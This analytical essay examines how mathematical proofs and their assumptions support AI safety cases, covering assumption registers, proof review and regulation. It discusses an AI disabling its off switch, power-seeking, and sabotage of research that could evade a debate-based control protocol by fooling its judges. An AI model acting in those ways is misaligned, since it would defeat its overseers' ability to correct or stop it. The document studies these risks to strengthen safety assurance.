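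Calling a bound "guaranteed" can hide its dependence on the model being right. The chance that the model is wrong may matter far more than the small risk calculated within it, as with the scientific risk reports that Ord and colleagues studied. A developer who advertised only the proved bound would be giving the risk for a world that exactly matches the model.

An accurate world model is easiest to build when the property to prove is narrow. To prove that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful, researchers would have to predict how every possible sequence affects the human body, which is far beyond current biology. Defenders of formal methods reply that they have more modest targets, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That proof needs a model of the machine and a list of sequences, and engineers might be able to produce both.

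This is a good reply, but it reduces what the proof can contribute to a safety case. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list may still make a new pathogen that is not on it. The developer would need other evidence that the list covers the most serious dangers, and that people cannot get around it by ordering harmless fragments and joining them.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have gone further and called provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. That claim is much harder to defend. The worst harms from AI would involve people and institutions, which are difficult to model precisely, and proofs about locks, chips and laboratory machines would not cover many of those harms. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* more cautiously describes avenues of research that "could plausibly" produce guarantees. A regulator should not mistake a research plan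 for a result about an existing AI system.

### The case for theorems

Some failures are too dangerous to test for directly. If a company connected a highly capable AI system to the outside world to see whether it would disable its off switch, the test itself could cause an accident. The company could use a weaker system or a fake switch, but the real system might behave differently if it could tell the switch was real.

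Theory can suggest what to measure. In the off-switch game, the machine's decision depends on how sure it is of its plan and how often it expects the human to be wrong. A developer can test for overconfidence on harmless tasks with known answers, and study how often human supervisors stop a good action or allow a bad one. These tests would not prove that the system will accept shutdown, but they could reveal a problem before anyone's safety depended on the switch.

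A theorem can also correct an informal argument. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that some people saw no reason for an AI system to resist shutdown unless somebody had programmed it to value its own survival. Their model shows that a machine can have a reason to disable its off switch even without a survival instinct. Others relied on Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to argue that a machine would resist shutdown in order to achieve its goal. In the model, though, a machine built to fetch coffee can have a reason to leave the switch alone if it isn't sure that anyone wants coffee.

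Precise assumptions are easier to criticize than vague claims. Carey could take the assumption that the machine's beliefs are correct, change one sign and calculate the result. Thorstad could build Dreamland because Turner and colleagues had specified exactly what they were counting. If they had claimed only that intelligent machines would probably want power, critics would have had to argue about what "probably" and "power" meant.

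Defenders of theory add that a theorem applies to every system that meets its assumptions, including systems not yet built, whereas a test of one model may reveal little about the next. This advantage is real but easy to overestimate. Developers can reuse the proof for each new system, but they have to check its assumptions again, which is usually the harder part. Because training methods also change, a theorem about agents that maximise reward may describe one generation of AI systems fairly well and the next badly.

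Stating a theorem's assumptions helps only if people who cite the theorem repeat them. Turner and colleagues had already published the main limits of their result when OpenAI wrote its sentence about power-seeking, but OpenAI's readers would have had to look up the original research to find those limits.

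## Would a register of assumptions prevent the problem?

An assumption register is a maintained list of the assumptions an argument rests on, with the evidence for each, its owner and what follows if it fails. It would spare readers of a safety case from looking up a theorem's conditions in the original research. A company that kept one would find it harder to write "proved" without stating assumptions A, B and C. A register would help much less with mistakes that nobody has noticed. A list of assumptions alone would have exposed one, or perhaps two, of the 11 gaps in the SP1 Hypercube proofs.

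### What an entry should hold

SP1 Hypercube has an optional memory protection feature, and its developers assumed in their proofs that it was off. As Gunton explains, the system's equations then force every instruction that runs to match the loaded program. With the feature on, the equations no longer require this. A register entry for the assumption could read:

- **Formal assumption:** public value number 151 is 0.
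- **In plain words:** memory protection is off.
- **Where the proof uses it:** in showing that each instruction comes from the loaded program.
- **What is lost if it fails:** the equations would accept instructions that nobody had checked against the program.
- **Evidence and date:** the setting in a named release, and the day someone looked.
- **Owner:** the engineer who controls the setting.
- **What would refute it:** a certificate produced with the value at 1.
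- **What triggers a new review:** a release that changes the feature, or a customer who asks for it.

The system's version matters as much as the date. Gunton complains that Succinct's proofs did not indicate which version of SP1 the developers had translated into Lean, so readers could not be sure that the proofs applied to the system in use.

An owner can switch memory protection off, but many assumptions are outside anyone's control. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, separate settings that a developer can enforce from expectations about attackers and facts about the world, such as hardware working as its manual says. They warn that a developer can always make a proof easier by assuming a weaker attacker. The owner of an assumption about attackers can only gather evidence and report any changes.

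*Defeater Cards* describes two more fields that a register could borrow. One records the expertise of the people who examined a concern, and the other explains why they raised or dismissed it. Without that explanation, a later reviewer can't tell whether they dismissed a concern after investigating it or because it was inconvenient.

### A register for the debate sketch

The two tables below show a completed register for five assumptions behind the debate safety case. The evidence is from Buhl and colleagues in May 2025. The company is hypothetical, so the owners are invented.

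| Assumption | Precise statement | In plain words | Where the argument uses it | What is lost if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ | Small doubts about the parts do not become a large doubt about the answer | The accuracy theorem | Debate gives no answer to many questions |
| Exploration guarantee | Neither debater could gain more than a small amount by changing its policy | Neither debater has left a much better strategy untried | The step from "rewards have levelled off" to "the debaters are near equilibrium" | The bound on the error rate |
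| Bounded judge error | Systematic error is at most β, a limit nobody has yet set | Judges rarely make the same mistake repeatedly | The step from "judges would accept it" to "it is true" | Training rewards answers that fool the judges |
| Low-stakes setting | r × k is small compared with the value at stake, where r is the most one decision can cost and k is the number of decisions between updates | A few bad decisions can do only a little damage | Correction during use, and the step from errors to harm | One mistake could be a disaster |
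| Isolation between runs | Sabotage takes Z bad actions, and those from different runs never combine | The agent cannot finish in one run what it began in another | The calculation of the chance of sabotage | Bad actions add up over many runs |

| Assumption | Evidence in May 2025 | Owner | What would refute it | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | **None** | Theory team | Slight changes to subclaim probabilities reverse many answers | A new kind of research question |
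| Exploration guarantee | **None**, and no robust method of getting any | Training team | Bob trains further against a fixed Alice, and Alice's reward falls sharply | Any further training |
| Bounded judge error | **None**; trial debates proposed | Head of judging | Judges repeatedly back the wrong side on questions with known answers | New judges, or a new model that imitates them |
| Low-stakes setting | Reasoning from the planned setup; threat modelling still to do | Security staff | Someone finds a way to do serious damage in a few actions | A more capable agent, or more access for it |
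| Isolation between runs | A plan to reset the data centre; no test | Data centre staff | Files survive a reset, or separate runs produce suspiciously similar errors | Any change to the reset procedure |

Three of the five assumptions have no evidence, and the other two rely on the company's plans for setting up its data centre. A reader can see this in the register in a few seconds, whereas the published diagram spreads the same information over several pages.

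Only stability is listed in this form among the accuracy theorem's conditions. The exploration guarantee is a way of showing that another condition, closeness to equilibrium, holds. The other three belong to the applicability claim, so a developer who copied the theorem's conditions into a register would leave them out.

Entries can also stop being true while the company follows its plan exactly. Continued training is supposed to keep the agent honest, but Buhl and colleagues note that it might also make the agent more capable, and a more capable agent might need fewer bad actions to sabotage research. The company therefore needs to review the low-stakes entry periodically, even if nobody changes the setup. Barrett and colleagues suggest monitoring during use to address doubts about the world outside the system.

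### What existing rules demand

Aviation has the closest precedent. Developers of software for civil aircraft follow a standard called DO-178C, and its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets them replace some tests with proofs. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues) describes a 2010 draft of the supplement. Under that draft, developers had to describe and justify every assumption behind a formal analysis, such as limits on the range of the data. If a set of formal statements turned out to be inconsistent, they had to resolve this before analysing anything further. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) explains that, under the version regulators adopted, developers should know, understand and justify all assumptions.

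Moy and Ledinot report that Airbus used proofs in place of some tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M, and that it verifies every assumption those proofs make. The proofs took less effort overall than the tests, partly because they made maintenance easier. It is unknown whether listing the assumptions made any aircraft safer. As of 2013, nobody had blamed any death since 1992, when the previous standard came out, on software that failed to implement its requirements. But that standard had no formal methods supplement, so the good record began without one. According to Cofer and Miller, in *DO-333 Case Studies*, NASA commissioned worked examples because it expected developers to need more guidance than the supplement gave.

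The UK government's Aqua Book recommends a similar practice for forecasts and cost models. Analysts should document their assumptions, and the officials who commission an analysis should understand them. Managers and regulators who rely on a theorem in a safety case should also understand its assumptions, because they are rarely the people who proved it.

The developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel publish the conditions of their proofs, and one episode suggests that this can be useful. In November 2012, after three and a half person-years of work, they finished a proof that seL4 stops separate groups of programs from passing information to each other through stored data. They warned that the proof might not cover leaks through parts of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the type of processor for which they had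 verified seL4. The kernel did not clear one piece of the processor's state when it switched between programs, so one program could use that state to signal to another.

Murray and van Oorschot, who tell this story, do not say that the warning led Lyons to the leak. But because of the warning, the discovery did not contradict anything the developers had claimed. Within months, researchers began a proof to find out whether the kernel needed to clear anything else.

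Lean can produce part of a register automatically. Its command `#print axioms` lists every axiom (a statement Lean accepts without proof) that a theorem depends on, even indirectly. The command would show which theorems use the four axioms that SP1 Hypercube's developers had added, including the one about memory protection. It also flags any proof that relies on a "sorry". It does not list the conditions written into the theorem itself, so it would have missed the assumption about JALR.

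None of this is strong evidence that registers change outcomes. Nobody seems to have compared projects that had to list their assumptions with similar projects that did not.

### Sideclaims and confidence arguments

*Assurance 2.0* puts assumptions inside the argument instead of in a separate list. Every step should eventually be deductive, so any condition a step needs becomes a sideclaim, which requires evidence like any other claim. If the developers cannot yet complete a step, they can add an unsupported claim worded only "something missing here". The example company could have put such a claim between its theorem and its claim about the error rate.

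The same framework offers a test for the evidence column of a register. Evidence e supports a claim c only if it is more likely when c is true than when c is false. One measure of this, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

Suppose the company supports assumption B, that its graders make no systematic mistakes, by reporting that they usually agree with one another. The probability of such agreement might be 0.9 if B is true. But graders who share a bias also agree, so the probability might be 0.8 if B is false. The measure is then 0.1/1.7, or about 0.06. For good results on questions with known answers, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.2, which gives 0.64. These probabilities are guesses, and *Assurance 2.0* does not generally recommend calculating such figures. But just asking how likely agreement would be if B were false would show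 that it is nearly worthless as evidence for B.

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues prefer to separate the safety argument from the confidence argument. Developers use the safety argument to explain how they have dealt with each hazard, and the confidence argument to explain why the safety argument should be believed. Each link in the safety argument, including the links to its assumptions, has its own piece of the confidence argument. There, the developers must give reasons for believing the link, identify the gaps in what they know, and explain why the remaining gaps are tolerable.

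Hawkins and colleagues separate the safety argument from the confidence argument because a single argument tends to grow long and rambling, with material added "just in case", until its weak points are hard to see. They also observe that evidence against the claim is most likely to be found where there is a gap. If nobody has checked a program for infinite loops, for example, a reviewer should ask how likely a check would be to find one. A register can serve as an index to the confidence argument. But if the company sent a regulator only the safety argument, the assumptions would again be in a document the regulator doesn't have.

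### The register and the SP1 gaps

Different checks would have exposed different gaps in the SP1 Hypercube proofs.

| Check | Instructions with a gap it would expose |
|---|---|
| Read each theorem's assumptions | JALR |
| Look for a case that meets all the assumptions | SLTI |
| Compare the proof's specification with a reference | LH, LHU, LW, LWU |
| List unfinished proofs with Lean's command | LB, LBU and the four above |
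| Compare the advertised instructions with the theorems | LUI, AUIPC, LD |

The assumption about JALR was already visible in the code, so a register that only copied it would have added nothing. The useful field records what is lost if the assumption fails, because to fill it in, someone would have had to ask what happens when the sum is not divisible by 4.

SLTI is a harder case, because one of the two contradictory assumptions did not appear in the text of the theorem. The developers had declared it 50 lines earlier, and Lean inserted it automatically. Anyone compiling a register has to start from the full theorem, including the assumptions Lean inserts. Even then, a reader could easily miss a contradiction between two assumptions with similar names.

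The safeguard is a satisfiability check, which looks for one case that meets every assumption at once. For SLTI, the developers could have run a program that uses the instruction and tested the assumptions on the row it produced. A row that meets them all proves that they are consistent. The developers could also have used Lean to try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. Finding one would have exposed the mistake, but failing to find one would not have shown that the assumptions were consistent, since a contradiction can be hard to find.

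The same check makes sense for theorems about AI training. A small artificial debate that met all the conditions of the accuracy theorem would prove that the theorem is not vacuous, but not that any real research question meets those conditions.

Neither check helps with the four instructions whose theorems described a one-byte load, because the mistake was in a definition. Ordinary testing would not have found it either. When Gunton's team ran SP1's program executor on 64 official tests, it passed 62 and failed only on JALR and an instruction that SP1 had never supported. The executor loaded data correctly, and only the specification in the proof was wrong. Finding the mistake required running that specification and the reference model on the same inputs and comparing the results.

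After the JALR fault was discovered, Alex Hicks had an AI agent list every theorem with its goal and assumptions, then judge whether each was reasonable under the RISC-V standard. This audit found the contradiction and the wrong specifications. Gunton thinks a person reading the lists of assumptions would have missed both.

### Missing entries, long lists and tidy forms

A register cannot include assumptions that its authors have not noticed. Proofs about software usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. "Row-hammer" attacks violate this assumption by repeatedly accessing nearby cells until a bit flips. Other assumptions are hidden in the mathematics. Murray and van Oorschot describe a model of an ARM processor that is about 7,000 lines long. Where the manual says that a value is unknown and may vary over time, the model always uses the same unknown value.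 They think this is probably harmless for the proofs in question, but they had to study the definitions closely to find it.

A register can reduce this problem in two ways. The team that writes it can keep a permanent entry for assumptions they have missed, like the "something missing here" claim, so the list never appears complete. They can also ask a different team to write what *Assurance 2.0* calls a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. People trying to break an argument have more reason to look for its unstated conditions, though they may share the first team's blind spots.

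A register can also be so long that people skip it. Computers can check some of the routine entries. Moy and Ledinot describe flight control software at Dassault-Aviation that relied on a few hundred assumptions, mostly about the ranges of numbers. Engineers used to justify these by hand. In trials, one analysis tool proved about 85% of them and a second tool proved the rest, which left far fewer for people to judge. No tool can prove that judges are unbiased, so that assumption belongs at the top of the list.

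A register can also make a safety case look more rigorous than it is. *Defeater Cards* warns of "defeater hacking", in which developers record minor concerns and leave out serious ones to make a case seem robust. Even a card completed honestly can be wrong. In one of the paper's own examples, the card for a drone that must avoid other aircraft reports that in two of eight test flights the drone reacted more than 1.5 seconds late, "violating the 2-s detection-to-action requirement". A delay of 1.6 seconds would not break a 2-second limit unless it added to another delay that the card doesn't mention. A reviewer who checked only that every box had an entry would miss this discrepancy.

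The best protection is to require entries that could turn out to be wrong. The cards' creators found that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work." A register would exclude these if it required each entry to name a specific observation that would refute it. It should also let authors write "none" under evidence without penalty, because requiring something in every box encourages people to invent evidence. It is still unclear how well such forms work, because the cards' creators have not yet studied how practitioners use the cards.

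### Capping a theorem at its weakest assumption

Suppose a regulator ruled that a safety case may give a theorem no more weight than the support for the theorem's weakest necessary assumption. The rule is correct as an upper limit, because a set of assumptions cannot be more likely to hold than its least likely member. It is also easy to apply, and it would have stopped the example company from relying on its theorem while C was untested.

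People may treat the ceiling as an estimate. The example company has five independent assumptions at 0.9, so the probability that all of them hold is 0.59, but the rule allows 0.9. With fifty such assumptions, the probability falls to about 0.005 and the rule still allows 0.9. Verbal ratings hide the same problem. *Assurance 2.0* suggests that 15 to 25 claims rated "high" should combine to give only "medium". If "high" means 0.97, the probability that twenty independent claims are all true is 0.54.

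A developer could also raise the ceiling without gathering any evidence, by splitting an entry. If an entry that covers both the graders and the training records has a probability of 0.81, splitting it into two independent entries at 0.9 each raises the ceiling to 0.9. The ceiling also doesn't rise when the developer strengthens any entry but the weakest. If one assumption has a probability of 0.6 and a second, independent one goes from 0.8 to 0.99, the chance that both hold rises from 0.48 to 0.59, but the ceiling stays at 0.6.

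The rule would also have to specify what an assumption is necessary for. There is no evidence for stability, so applying the rule to the debate theorem as a whole would give the theorem no weight. But debate needs stability to be useful, not to be safe, so a regulator would have to apply the rule separately to each claim that the theorem supports.

The rule works better as a first test than as a final score. A regulator could refuse to count a theorem towards any claim that depends on an entry that has no evidence, and then combine the remaining entries properly.

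## Who should review theoretical claims, and what can review catch?

A register's quality depends on the people who fill it in, so a regulator will also want somebody independent to check how a developer has used a theorem. That involves three jobs. A derivation review checks that the theorem follows from its assumptions. An applicability review checks that the assumptions fit the real system and that the conclusion means what the safety case needs it to mean. A reporting review checks that the safety case describes the theorem accurately.

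Few people could do all of this well. The example company, which trains its system on human grades, would need something like the following.

| Review | Who could do it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Mathematicians in the field, with proof-checking software | The full proof, every definition, and enough computing power to run the checks |
| Applicability | Engineers who know the training method, psychologists who study human judgement, security staff | Training records, the graders' work, the system itself, and permission to run trials |
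| Reporting | Anyone who can follow the theorem's statement, ideally one of its authors | The theorem, the safety case, and every summary or advertisement based on them |

Checking how a result is reported is also easier than checking its proof. A reviewer could have corrected the claims made about VIPER in an afternoon, whereas experts missed the error in OCB2's security proof for 14 years.

### Derivation review has become fast

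In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all of its computer calculations. Hales then led a project to produce a machine-checked version. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that this took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's AI recently took 11 days to turn a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean.

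On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
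2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several independently written checkers accepted it, and two of the checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of these checks with the help of an AI coding agent. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules, and one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

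The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short and famous, so it is easy to check. Other statements are much harder. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses a recent machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The definitions needed to understand what was proved take up about 5,600 lines, and the blogger had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The post also looks at 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees a paper alongside a Lean file could easily assume so.

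A theorem about AI training would be closer to the classification than to the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib has no vetted definition of a debater or a systematic mistake by a grader. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, it would also need an applicability review to compare it with a real system.

If proofs become easy to produce, that review could become more of a burden. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) says that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. A developer with the same tools could ask an AI system to prove a bound on the error rate, and to keep adding assumptions until the proof succeeds. Every theorem produced this way would pass a derivation review, but someone would still have to find out whether its assumptions hold, and trials with human graders take as long as they did before. The applicability and reporting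 reviews will therefore limit how much most theorems in AI safety cases can be trusted.

### Does anyone have to understand the proof?

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, 1979) argues that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result. The paper describes an American and a Japanese group who had proved contradictory results in topology. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. Opinion shifted toward the American result only when a third group produced a new proof that supported it.

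De Millo and his co-authors thought that proofs about computer programs would never get this kind of attention, because they are long and tedious and nobody wants to read them. They concluded that such proofs could not earn the trust that ordinary theorems do.

The philosopher James Fetzer rejected this reasoning in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether anyone has read it or admires it. His own objection was that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process. No proof can guarantee how a physical machine will behave, so confidence in it has to come partly from observation.

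Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, wrote to the journal calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and saying that nobody in the field believed proofs could guarantee the behaviour of hardware. This was a fair description of specialists, but VIPER's sellers were then advertising a proof that the chip conformed to its specification. John Dobson and Brian Randell (1989) aptly titled their reply *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality*.

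The Riemann proof counts against De Millo and his co-authors, because the Lean community had good grounds for confidence even though nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day. But there was still a social process, in which people vetted the statement, wrote rival checkers and repeated each other's runs. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls belief in Lean-verified results "basically an appeal to authority" until one has studied the proof oneself. That is true of most readers, but a result that dozens of strangers can recheck in an afternoon deserves more trust than one approved by two anonymous referees.

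Fetzer's objection has held up better because it concerns the gap between a mathematical object and a real one, which improvements in proof checkers do not address. The gap is wider for AI training than it was for software because some of the assumptions are about people.

### How well do AI reviewers do?

The AI agent that Alex Hicks used to audit SP1 Hypercube's proofs found contradictory assumptions and wrong specifications that people had missed. According to Gunton, Hicks gave the agent the fault in the jump instruction as an example of what to look for. The audit is good evidence that AI can help review what a theorem states, as well as whether the proof is valid. But Gunton gives no count of false alarms, and the agent could compare each theorem with a detailed public standard. No such standard exists for checking whether a company's graders make systematic mistakes.

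Evidence about less clear-cut judgements is discouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals would be preferred by experienced researchers. An AI model wrote the proposals. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements where the scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs.

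The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, but apparently on only about 4 of the other 18, perhaps because models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

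TASTE uses proposals for experiments and treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers, so it does not measure proof review. But an applicability reviewer needs similar judgement to decide which of ten assumptions deserves a month of investigation.

AI models do much better at research when they have a numerical measure of success. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments for eight open-ended problems while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost. An AI reviewer might therefore be useful for designing trials of the company's graders, once a person has identified the graders as the main concern.

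### What independent assessors have missed

The UK's defence and railway industries use independent safety assessors. An assessor is separate from the people who design and run a system, and judges whether its safety requirements are adequate and whether the system meets them. That job includes checking whether a theoretical result applies to the system and whether the safety case reports it accurately, but an assessor whose expertise is in trains or aircraft may have to accept the proof itself without checking it.

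The Nimrod review shows how an assessor can fail. The Ministry of Defence's project team, not the manufacturer, hired QinetiQ as independent adviser on the aircraft's safety case. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ supported the manufacturer's work without reading any of the manufacturer's reports. QinetiQ needed no specialist knowledge to avoid this failure, and being hired by someone other than the manufacturer did not prevent it.

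American space and defence projects often use independent verification and validation, in which a separate team repeats or extends the developer's own checks. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. The team should not have worked on the system, should choose for itself what to examine, and should have a budget that the developer doesn't control.

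Such a team can still examine the wrong thing. In April 1999 a Titan IV rocket left a military communications satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a constant as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. Independent reviewers had checked the flight software, but with default constants rather than the ones loaded for that flight. An AI company could make the same mistake by giving its reviewers an earlier version of a model, or the model without the tools it will have once deployed.

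Journal referees mostly check a theorem's derivation. They cannot check whether the theorem applies to a system that a company will later build, because they do not see that system and they finish their review before anyone cites the theorem in a safety case. They also miss some derivation errors, as the faulty proofs in cryptography show.

SP1 Hypercube offers a small comparison between outsiders and insiders. Gunton explains that Nethermind, an outside firm, was assigned the proofs for the arithmetic and logic instructions, while Succinct itself handled jumps and memory. Nethermind's proofs were complete and correct for 40 of its 41 instructions, and Succinct's for 11 of its 21. This is weak evidence for hiring outsiders, because arithmetic may be easier to prove. Nethermind's one mistake was the contradiction in the theorem about SLTI, so good specialists still needed a reviewer.

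### What the rules require in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter comes closest to requiring independent review. Companies that sign it agree to use independent external evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search for qualified evaluators but find none. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience testing models.

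Signatories also have to explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. To do this properly, a developer who relied on a theorem would have to list its main assumptions. The code lets companies use literature reviews when they assess a risk, so a company could include a theorem in its assessment without having a specialist review it.

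California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has weaker rules on review but a useful rule on reporting. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but they do not have to use any. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An unqualified claim that an AI system is "proved" safe might break this rule. However, the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a developer who had misunderstood the theorem could rely on that exemption.

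In September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and "morally binding", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and it provides for internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards.

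None of these rules appears to mention mathematical proof as evidence of safety or to require a reviewer who is competent to judge it. A regulator who receives a proof will have to decide who should review it without guidance from the rules.

### Time, access, money and people

Outside reviewers usually have little time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a recent review of an OpenAI model for biological risks. SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model. Still, SecureBio found that an early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, and OpenAI responded with a new version that refused them all.

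SecureBio could work this fast because it had benchmarks from earlier reviews. A theorem's reviewers could also prepare by designing trials for the graders months ahead, since the theorem's assumptions are known before the company finishes training the system. They should not count on a government deadline to give them time. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 set a voluntary government review period of 30 days, after an earlier draft proposed 90.

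Secrecy is a problem mainly for applicability reviews. OpenAI gave SecureBio an unreleased version of its model with no biological safeguards, so companies can grant deep access when they want to. Reporting reviews need much less access. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined Anthropic's published report on Claude Mythos 5.2 and found it unclear how often the model had recognised that it was being tested, because the wording was confusing and the results were incomplete. Outsiders can find such gaps by reading the report, but they need the company to supply the missing information.

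Reviewers paid by the developer have a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories had auditors randomly assigned to them. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits than auditors whom factories chose and paid, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

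AI regulators could copy the central fund and the random assignment, but repeating the measurements would be harder. A second inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney, but two honest experts may disagree about whether graders are biased. Random assignment also needs a large pool of qualified people. Only a few dozen people in the world may be qualified to review a theorem about AI debate, and many of them work for AI companies or collaborate with them.

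A regulator can save scarce experts' time by reserving them for applicability reviews, where they would work with safety engineers. Feakins and colleagues want much closer collaboration between those two groups. Software can do most of a derivation review, and an AI agent can compare definitions with a written standard where one exists. The people who proved the theorem can do a reporting review in an hour or two by reading the sentences that cite their work. If they work for the developer, an outside mathematician should do it.

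The procedure that Baig and colleagues used would also be easy to adopt. Agreement between researchers rose from 53% before discussion to 68% for confident judgements afterwards, partly because some people had misread a proposal the first time. Higher agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because people can talk each other into a mistake, but reviewers who write down their own views first are less likely to copy the most senior person.

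Some AI researchers propose that a second team write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, for the regulator to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities have considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Their objection is a reason for caution about the format, but it doesn't show that an opposing team is a bad idea for theorems. A team assigned to find one situation in which an assumption fails has a clear task, and anyone can check what it finds.

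Regulators could also measure how much reviewers miss. They could plant mistakes in a practice safety case, such as a pair of contradictory assumptions or a summary that leaves out a condition, and count how many the reviewers find. If a panel found only four out of ten, its approval of a real theorem would deserve little weight. A high score would be less informative, because the most important mistakes may be of a kind nobody thought to plant.
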